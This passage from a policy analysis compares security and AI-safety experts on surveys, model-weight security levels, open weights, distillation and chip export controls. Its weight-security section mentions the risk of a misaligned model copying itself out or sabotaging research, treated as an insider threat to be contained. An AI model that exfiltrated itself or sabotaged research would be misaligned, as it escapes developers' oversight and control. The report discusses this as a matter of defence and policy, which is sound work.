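The two categories rated most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors ranked last. Romanosky and colleagues concluded that progress would probably depend on states, companies and nongovernmental organisations. They suggested disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which would protect researchers from being sued or prosecuted for looking for dangerous flaws in a company's model.

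The RAND panel's low ranking of mandatory audits does not necessarily conflict with the 2024 survey of safety experts by Risto Uuk and his colleagues, in which outside audits were the most popular choice. That survey assumed that measures would be adopted and enforced, whereas the RAND panel also had to judge whether the government could put them in place. The same expert could therefore honestly rank mandatory audits first in the 2024 survey and near the bottom on the RAND panel.

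Accounts differ on whether the panel doubted both the desirability of the measures (whether the country should adopt them) and their feasibility (whether it could adopt and run them), or only their feasibility. According to RAND's summary, the panel found most categories uncertain on both counts. According to a ThinkTankWeekly digest of Romanosky and colleagues, the experts considered nearly all the categories desirable and doubted only that they were feasible. If the digest is right, the panel was much closer to the safety experts than its ranking suggests, but RAND's own account is more reliable.

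In both accounts, feasibility was a problem, and RAND reports that doubts about it grew from the first round to the last. One obvious cause is that President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and immediately rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The panel thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the next five to ten years. That judgment is partly a political forecast and could change after an election or a disaster.

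Dropout might also have lowered the average scores. The panel had 24 experts according to RAND, but 16 according to the ThinkTankWeekly digest. The smaller number could be the people who finished all three rounds, or it could be a mistake. If a third of the panel did leave, average scores could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. For example, if 16 experts rate a measure's feasibility at 2 and eight rate it at 4, the average is 2.7, but it drops to 2.0 if those eight leave. RAND's summary doesn't include figures for each round that would settle this.

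The digest also reports that the panel expected legal measures to work best on AI developers (an average score of 3.3) and worst on malicious users (2.3). This matters for security officials because malicious use was the practitioners' leading threat. A law requiring companies to test their models, for example, has little direct effect on a foreign intelligence service that has stolen one.

The 272 experts in the larger study by Saeri and colleagues were less doubtful about compulsory rules. They thought that voluntary action by developers needed to be backed by rules and enforcement, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They came from many countries, including some whose governments were already regulating AI.

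### What foreign-policy experts expected

The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, surveyed 350 foreign-policy experts about how AI and its governance would look in 2035. More than 80 percent expected governance to be fragmented, and only 5 percent thought that domestic regulators and courts would keep pace with the technology. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. Respondents saw an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely route to binding rules, though Brandt and Segal consider such an agreement unlikely.

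These predictions don't show what the experts recommend. An expert who expects fragmented governance may want a world regulator or may be glad that there won't be one. The survey is more useful for showing a disagreement that affects several policies. Forty-six percent expected a few actors to keep control of frontier development, while 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Export controls and compute thresholds are much more likely to work if a few actors keep control.

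### Practitioners' answers and published advice

The practitioners agree with their field's published advice on several subjects, including that government needs more testing and more in-house technical expertise, and that AI has large military benefits. Only 2 percent of respondents thought AI offered the armed forces no significant opportunities. In 2021, the *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence already included the rule that only humans should authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

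| Subject | Practitioners in 2026 | Reports and official plans |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control to AI | 39% put gradual loss of human agency among their top three threats | A main concern for Mitre and CNAS, but missing from the AI Action Plan's list of risks to evaluate |
| Pace of development | 29% favour speed; 32% favour safety | The Action Plan calls for faster adoption and fewer rules |
| Autonomous weapons | 61% want arms-control agreements; 56% would ban lethal force without human authorisation | The 2021 Commission opposed a global ban |
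| Licensing | No published result | Gladstone in favour; most others silent; the Action Plan against new restrictions |

Respondents differed most from official policy on pace. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Only 2 percent of respondents strongly prioritised speed, although almost half of those with government experience had worked at the Pentagon. But the strategy covers military use of AI, whereas the survey question was about AI development in general, and someone could want to adopt existing models quickly and develop new ones more slowly.

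The simplest explanation for the differences is that people who worry about AI were probably more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions. If, hypothetically, only 40 percent of the 239 invited people who didn't complete the survey supported arms-control agreements, support among all 350 would be 47 percent, well below the 61 percent among respondents. The data don't rule this out. But sampling can't explain away everything. Even if they were unrepresentative, about 40 experienced practitioners put the gradual loss of human agency among their top three threats.

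Funding is more likely to have influenced the questions than the answers. The project began as a partnership with the Future of Life Institute to measure how policymakers weigh the risk of losing control against the benefits of advanced AI. A survey funded by a chip company might have asked how much risk Americans should accept from falling behind China. The options also always appeared in the same order, which can favour those near the top. At the launch, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute used the results to call for talks with China on AI risks and more help for poorly funded cyber defenders. But speed and safety nearly tied and international coordination came last, which are unlikely results for a campaigner to have engineered.

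The survey opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Several respondents said their forecasts had shortened in recent months, so newer evidence probably explains some of the difference from reports written in 2021 or 2025. But timing doesn't fully explain the difference, because the Atlantic Council also published in 2026 and loss of control isn't among its main findings. The survey closed before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. Tkeshelashvili thinks the break-ins would have changed the survey's results, most likely by increasing concern.

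That leaves the difference between a personal view and an institution's advice. An anonymous official can describe a danger without proposing a solution or defending a budget. Someone writing for a think tank or a White House needs recommendations that colleagues will sign and the current administration might accept. Measures can drop out at that stage, as when members of the RAND panel rated mandatory rules lower at least partly because they didn't expect Washington to adopt them. Similarly, Politico's 2023 investigation found that RAND staff had privately circulated a licensing proposal that never became the institution's position.

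However, this compares different groups of people. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept respondents' names confidential, so nobody outside the project can tell whether any respondents helped write the published reports. The survey is good evidence that worry about losing control of AI is common among practitioners who work on the technology. It is much weaker evidence that they support strict regulation in private but leave it out of their public advice.

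## Protecting model weights: the strongest agreement and its limits

Advisers from both groups want AI companies to guard model weights much better, and some of them are writing a security standard together. They disagree about how much outsiders should see, whether companies should be free to publish weights, and what a company should do with the lead that good security protects. That lead is short, as the best open-weight model in December 2026 was about three months behind the best model sold to the public. By then, US agencies had also accused Chinese companies of learning from American models without stealing their weights.

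### What a thief gets

The standard analysis is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier companies and six government security specialists. The researchers thank both Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, and Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director. The two groups therefore agree on this measure partly because they worked on it together.

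RAND concentrated on weights because they combine the computing power, data and engineering improvements that make a frontier model expensive. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A thief with the weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of the network's design, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. RAND estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. At that price, $78 million would buy about 12 trillion words of output.

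Weights are also easier to guard than ideas. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. The weights fill terabytes, and most staff can use them through software that doesn't allow copying.

Safety experts also want these defences in case a model tries to copy itself out. Lisa Thiergart directs the Security Level 5 Task Force, an Institute for Security and Technology project that is preparing companies for attacks by the most capable states. According to Foresight Institute's profile, *Lisa Thiergart*, the project aims to keep unsafe models away from malicious states and groups, and to contain the risk of losing control for long enough to develop alignment methods. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat and expect the defences against it to overlap substantially with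 those against spies. But their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, so a company could meet it in full and still be unprepared for a model that sabotages research.

### Five levels of security

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their money, skills, staff and existing access. Each class can do everything the weaker ones can. The researchers listed 38 possible routes to a model's weights, asked experts how feasible each route was for each class, and used the answers to decide which defences are needed against each class. This produced five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

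| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tighter limits on who can reach the weights; two independent layers of defence |
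| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can each mount more than 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | An isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers |

The definition of SL5, the highest level, is more tentative than the others. A system at any of the first four levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, while at SL5 a company "could plausibly" claim to thwart most of them.

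One of these defences is a limit on outgoing data. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the only link out of the building carries 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights would take about 230 days of continuous traffic, even for an intruder who had beaten every other defence. Text takes up so little space that the same link could carry several hundred conversations with the model at once. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would do severe harm to legitimate use. Both views make sense, but for different models. Several hundred conversations at once might be enough for a research team but would be far too few for a product with millions of customers.

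The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some insisted on limiting access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, a limit others called unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national-security agencies.

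### Company security in 2026

According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, frontier companies are probably still around SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders, not states. In a recorded talk, *Security*, the head of the SL5 Task Force placed most companies slightly lower, between SL2 and SL3, and a few at the start of SL4. Both estimates are personal judgements, and the speaker acknowledged that nobody states the levels publicly.

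The reported breaches fit these estimates. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In April 2026 an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's account, on the day the company announced the model's limited release. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but a foreign intelligence service can attack far harder targets than a contractor's account.

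The task force began work in March 2025 and wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A company would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each housed in a single building with a physical limit on outgoing data. Staff would have to move anything over that limit on encrypted drives. The draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to prepare. Contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), though contributing doesn't imply endorsement.

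Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against the most capable states. If those links can't be secured, companies might be unable to spread a training run across several sites, which would be a major sacrifice for security.

Both groups see a role for government in protecting model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) supports this on economic grounds, because each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the public instead of the company. Private firms also have no counterintelligence service. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, therefore proposed a national effort to reach the top level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. IAPS's *After Mythos* makes more modest proposals, including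 a small trial of secure computing for running models and voluntary help from the NSA in detecting threats.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Security measures that protect model weights from spies can also exclude outside critics. RAND's higher security levels limit access to the weights and treat details of the security system as sensitive. When a company wants to give fewer people access, independent auditors and academics are the easiest to exclude. Outside audits were the most popular measure in the 2024 survey by Uuk and his colleagues, so a security programme that prevented them would take away something safety experts value highly.

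RAND recognised part of this problem. It accepted that companies have good reasons to keep some security plans private, but warned that one security team's idiosyncratic view could affect far more people than the company's owners. Its five levels are meant to give officials and companies a shared way to discuss how secure a model is without publishing the details.

An auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights to test a model and can use the same restricted software that employees use. Under the draft standard, research on a model's internal workings takes place inside the enclaves, so an approved outsider could do it there too. This solves the technical problem, but the company still decides which auditors get access. RAND's levels require outside testers, but those testers look for ways into the system and don't check whether the model is dangerous. A government that wanted both security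 and scrutiny would have to give inspectors a right of entry.

Models that a company never releases are the hardest to scrutinize. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 is mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, when a model may be worth more for doing research inside the company than as a product. Thousands of outsiders look for faults in a public model within days of its release, but only the company's staff and the people they invite can check an internal one.

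### Open weights

Security writers disagree about open weights. Gladstone's 2024 plan would have banned publishing the weights of models in its higher tiers, while the 2025 AI Action Plan encourages open models and leaves the decision to release a model's weights to its developer.

Safety experts disagree too, mostly about how capable a model must be before publishing it is too dangerous. RAND takes a typical middle position, that the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it.

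The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts many of the benefits the Action Plan claims for open models, but warns in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the weights. Some open models refuse very little to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

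Refusals matter less when a model isn't good enough to do much harm. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. So even a company committed to open weights now makes publication depend on capability. But two weeks is very little time to decide on a release that nobody can reverse. By the end of October, a wave of serious software vulnerabilities had led the AI researcher Nathan Lambert to ask, in the title of a 2026 piece, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

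The strongest argument against an American ban is that the leading open models are Chinese. Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. By then, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was already available and scored higher on a general index. Blocking Ergo would have denied criminals little that they couldn't already download. The argument doesn't apply to the best closed American models, since publishing those would give everyone abilities that no open model yet has. A rule could therefore allow publication of any model no more dangerous than the best one already available. The weakness of such a rule is that the world's most careless developer would set the standard for everyone else.

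### Copying a model without its weights

A rival can also learn from a model by using it. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is common and often legitimate, for example when a company makes a smaller version of its own product. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms of distilling models on an industrial scale without permission: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

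The agencies say that the firms have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The firms reached the models through ordinary developer access, cloud providers, intermediaries that hid where requests came from, and premium subscriptions shared among teams. The agencies believe that distillation is the core of these firms' strategy and makes development much faster and cheaper.

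Some details in the advisory can't be right. It says DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on outputs collected between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. R1 was released in January 2025, before most of the models on the list. These errors don't disprove the general charge, but they are a reason to be careful with the agencies' account of which models were trained on which other models' outputs.

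Weight security can't stop distillation of a public model, because distillation needs only the model's answers. Customers receive those however well the weights are protected. The agencies recommend that companies watch for suspicious patterns of use, share information with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm honest customers whom a company suspects by mistake.

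The draft SL5 standard includes outputs that a rival could use for distillation among the assets to protect. Protecting these outputs is realistic only for a model that the company uses only internally.

### How much time weight security buys

Security delays a thief from when they would have stolen a model until they could have got an equally good one anyway. Open-weight models give a rough idea of when that would be.

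Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when the best public closed models first reached the scores of today's open ones. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

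The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in hacking ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models of the spring. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some scores come from only a few tests. In July, AISI's tests, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, showed a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's later results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest a gap of about five months.

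Suppose a foreign intelligence service would steal a company's new model one month after training ends unless the company had better security. With better security, the service would have to wait for an equally good open model. If open models trail publicly released ones by three months in general ability and six to seven months in hacking, the time gained depends on how long the company keeps its model to itself before releasing it.

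| Time between finishing the model and releasing it | Time gained, general ability | Time gained, hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 5–6 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 7–8 months |
| 6 months | 8 months | 11–12 months |

In the second row, for example, the company releases the model after two months, and an open model matches it three months later. The rival therefore waits five months instead of one, a gain of four months.

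The first column is the largest unknown. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but outsiders can't tell how much earlier. The rival may also have private models that are better than anything it has published. If a Chinese company also withholds its models for two months, the four months in the second row shrink to two.

The size of the gap is uncertain. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. If developers train their models to do well on public tests, a three-month gap could understate the real lead. IAPS puts China's AI industry as a whole seven to eight months behind.

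Keeping a model private also lengthens the lead in a way the table leaves out, because rivals need to query a model to distil it. This means the best-protected models are also the hardest for outsiders to examine.

These periods are short compared with the time it takes to improve security. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to the highest security level within six months of deciding to. A company that decided only after training a dangerous model could take twice as long to secure it as open models currently take to catch up with a public one, so it would have to decide before the model existed.

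### Keeping the lead or spending it

Suppose weight security gives an American company a four-month lead. A security writer would want the company to keep that lead, because it deters rivals and gives the armed forces time to adopt the technology. A safety expert would want the company to be able to use the time to test the model and learn to control it. Since a thief could keep developing a stolen model while the company paused, weight security makes it easier for the company to slow down, but doesn't ensure that it will.

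The security writer objects that four months of testing would use up the company's lead, leaving it level with its rival and with no spare time to deal with the next dangerous model. The safety expert can answer that a lead provides no safety if nobody is ever allowed to use it. Who is right depends on what four months of safety work would achieve. If it could reveal a serious fault that the developers knew how to fix, the delay would be worthwhile. If controlling the model would take years, the company would lose its advantage and still have an unsafe model.

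Better security might also encourage companies to take more risk. Some have published policies that require stronger protection before they move on to more dangerous models, so reaching SL5 could remove one of the last obstacles to automating AI research. That would be the opposite of the halt Barnett and Scher want. Thiergart and colleagues also designed their standard to account for competition and the need for fast innovation. Their best defence is that companies are heading for automated research with or without the standard. They cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. If those systems were unsecured, they would expose the public to the risk of theft as well as loss of control.

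Even the longest gain in the table, 12 months, is less than the 18 months of warning in Gladstone's 2024 example. Weight security stops a rival from catching up immediately by stealing the weights, but it doesn't slow the rival's own research. A developer that needed to pause for several years would also need the rival to slow down, either by agreement or because it couldn't get enough chips.

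## Export controls on chips: agreement on the measure, disagreement on its purpose

The US government has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and advisers from both groups want the controls to continue. Security writers mostly want the controls to preserve an American lead. Many safety experts instead want fewer developers at the frontier, more time for safety work, and a supply of chips that inspectors could count if states ever agreed to limit AI. These aims call for different policies on tracking chips, selling to allies and bargaining with China. Chips still reach China in large numbers, and nobody has reliably measured how far the controls have held its developers back.

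### Which chips and machines need a licence

Companies need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to export controlled chips. BIS decides which chips to control mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 in both cases. Since late 2023, data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China. Some weaker chips also need one if their performance is high for their size, because buyers could otherwise make up the difference by connecting more of them.

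Chip companies can design products to fall just under published export limits. The 2022 rules restricted fast chips only if they also had very fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower connections but calculated as fast as its best chip. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS dropped the connection-speed condition in 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20. That chip calculates slowly enough to stay under the limit but has fast memory, which matters more for running models than for training them.

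A country that can't buy chips can try to make them, so the controls also cover chipmaking machines. The United States can't enforce the machine controls alone, because two of the main suppliers are ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would give allies 150 days to align their rules with American ones. It would also require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines already in China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). ASML still expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China.

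### Rented chips and smuggled chips

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that rents a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. It exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use.

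According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H200s. By the calculation used earlier for Gladstone's "breakout time", 760 chips would have needed about 26 months to train GPT-4 with 2023 methods. If algorithms have improved sixfold a year since then, they could now train an equivalent model in less than four days. Like a fixed threshold on training compute, the limit will loosen every year unless BIS lowers it.

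The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators without crossing it. Those chips wouldn't help much with training a frontier model, which needs chips to work together, but they would be enough to run many copies of a finished one. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out another gap: Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

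Smugglers usually send chips through a third country, so the November rule requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely transit points. American companies operating there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

### From October 2022 to December 2026

The Biden administration introduced the controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that, since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is located. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to the whole world and to some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. By then the government had applied export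 law to a model in a separate order.

Policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In September it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries, and China responded with wider controls on rare earths. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October, both governments suspended these measures for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) implemented the US suspension.

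In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on such sales from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The new policy caps shipments of each product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States and requires buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

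Deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips to China were still negligible in July 2026, and both Washington and Beijing were scrutinising them, according to Li (2026), *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of BIS had at some point pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

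Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a company that US officials suspect of helping China get restricted chips. US authorities also suspect the Megaspeed executive of spying for China, which Beijing denies, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Within a week of the resignation, the US government issued the rule on rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned.

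In early December 2026, companies could still apply to sell H200s to China, but Nvidia wasn't shipping any. US policy still barred sales of its newer Blackwell chips, and Congress was preparing to write that ban into law. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. None of the three had passed yet. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), published the same day, the head of an AI safety advocacy group gave up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple would pass.

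### A lead or a brake

The security case for export controls is that frontier models need chips, and a rival with fewer chips will have weaker models and run fewer copies of them. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. The November rule gives a narrower reason, that advanced computing could help an adversary develop weapons, spy and spread disinformation. Neither aim has an end date, so by this reasoning the government should keep the controls if they work.

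Safety experts worry about the leader's actions as well as the rival's. They value a slower rival mainly because the leader could then more easily stop and test a dangerous model. Gladstone's 2024 plan also used export controls to gain time. Such controls limit the number of developers who could cause an accident or would have to join an agreement. Because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips, inspectors could count the chips at the factory and later check that none had gone missing. The "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher want governments to build would be very hard to operate without this count.

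The main surveys of safety experts didn't cover export controls, so the case for them on these grounds comes from individual writers and organisations. Some advisers, including Harris and Harris, want a long American lead for both sets of reasons.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, shows how the same measure can serve one purpose much better than the other. It would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips after export. The Commerce Department could choose among methods such as inspections, written company assurances and signals from the chip itself.

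The signalling method relies on the speed of light. A server in Singapore sends a coded message that only a particular chip can answer, and times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, and an answer from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. The check can therefore show that a chip licensed for Singapore isn't in Beijing, but it can't give an address, and a smuggler could defeat it by extracting the chip's secret key.

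The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. On 30 November, though, the company said it would require specialist cloud providers outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for government audits.

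*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a self-described non-expert, identifies a weakness in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill allows "periodic" inspections but doesn't say they must be unannounced, so an owner with advance notice could move chips in or out before the inspectors arrived. The requirement could also take up to a year to begin after the bill became law.

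If the bill worked as intended, it would nearly satisfy a security writer, because it would catch chips on their way to China. An agreement to limit AI would need much more. China would want to know what American companies were doing with their chips, and the bill covers only exports. China would also have to trust the checks. Beijing would see a tracking system designed and run by the United States as a means of spying, and Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible hidden tracking in the H20 chip. Safety experts who want verification therefore have reason to push for a method that both governments can examine, and to test it on American data centres first.

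### Allies and bargains

The purposes also conflict over sales to friendly countries. The AI Action Plan holds that selling chips to allies strengthens the American lead, because the allies come to depend on American technology and the revenue pays for the next generation of chips. But if the goal is to have fewer developers at the frontier, a huge data centre in an allied country could also be a problem. A safety expert might still approve the sale on condition that the buyer protected model weights and tested its models.

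The AI Diffusion Rule came close to that position. It offered large clusters of chips to countries and companies willing to accept certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. When the administration withdrew the rule, it lost a tool it could have used to reward careful foreign developers. The November rule adds licence requirements for five countries because of smuggling and has no conditions on the safety of their models.

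A security writer wants to stop Chinese developers from renting chips remotely, because renting gives China computing power it couldn't import. But the owner of a data centre can see roughly how much computing a customer uses and can cut the customer off, neither of which is possible with a smuggled chip. A safety expert who cares most about oversight could therefore prefer that Chinese developers rent chips under supervision. That supervision might be lax, though, because the owner earns money from every hour of use.

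The two purposes differ most on whether to trade the controls away. A government that wants a permanent lead should give up almost nothing, because anything China offers in return is likely to be worth less, while one that wants mutual restraint should be willing to sell chips in exchange for limits it can check. China has no reason to accept such limits if the controls can never end. The ban in the AI Overwatch Act could lapse after 18 months, which suits a negotiation better than a permanent lead, although Congress could extend it.

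So far Washington has traded chip controls for things other than restraint on AI. It allowed H200 sales after a summit with Xi and took a share of the money, but the sales weakened the US lead and were not conditional on any limit on Chinese AI. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed Trump over the negotiations when he met Xi again in September 2026. A deal that safety experts could support would also need careful timing, because the United States can't take chips back if China breaks its promises. It could release a batch of chips after each successful inspection.

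### How many chips get through

The research firm SemiAnalysis, where Nanos and colleagues work, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips.

Part of the evidence is public. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports shipping there. Much of this difference is innocent, since China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first shipped. The figures also include ordinary, unrestricted servers. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the servers must contain AI chips because those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. They put the value of this trade at about $11 billion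 or more in 2026.

At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips, which would account for less than a third of the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate covers other years and routes and relies on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't check it. The evidence that large-scale smuggling exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size. Huang acknowledged to the Senate on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

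Even 1 million chips would be modest next to American capacity. ABC News, citing the International Energy Agency, reports that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected to spend 75 percent more in 2026. The 2026 total would be about $700 billion, more than 60 times the value of the visible trade, though it includes buildings and power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset and China about 15 percent. These figures are for March 2025 and cover only a fraction of the world's capacity, and a public dataset is most likely to miss smuggled clusters.

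### Why the gap between models can't settle the question

IAPS estimates that China's AI industry is only seven to eight months behind, despite a fivefold disadvantage in computing. A critic could conclude from this that the controls have failed.

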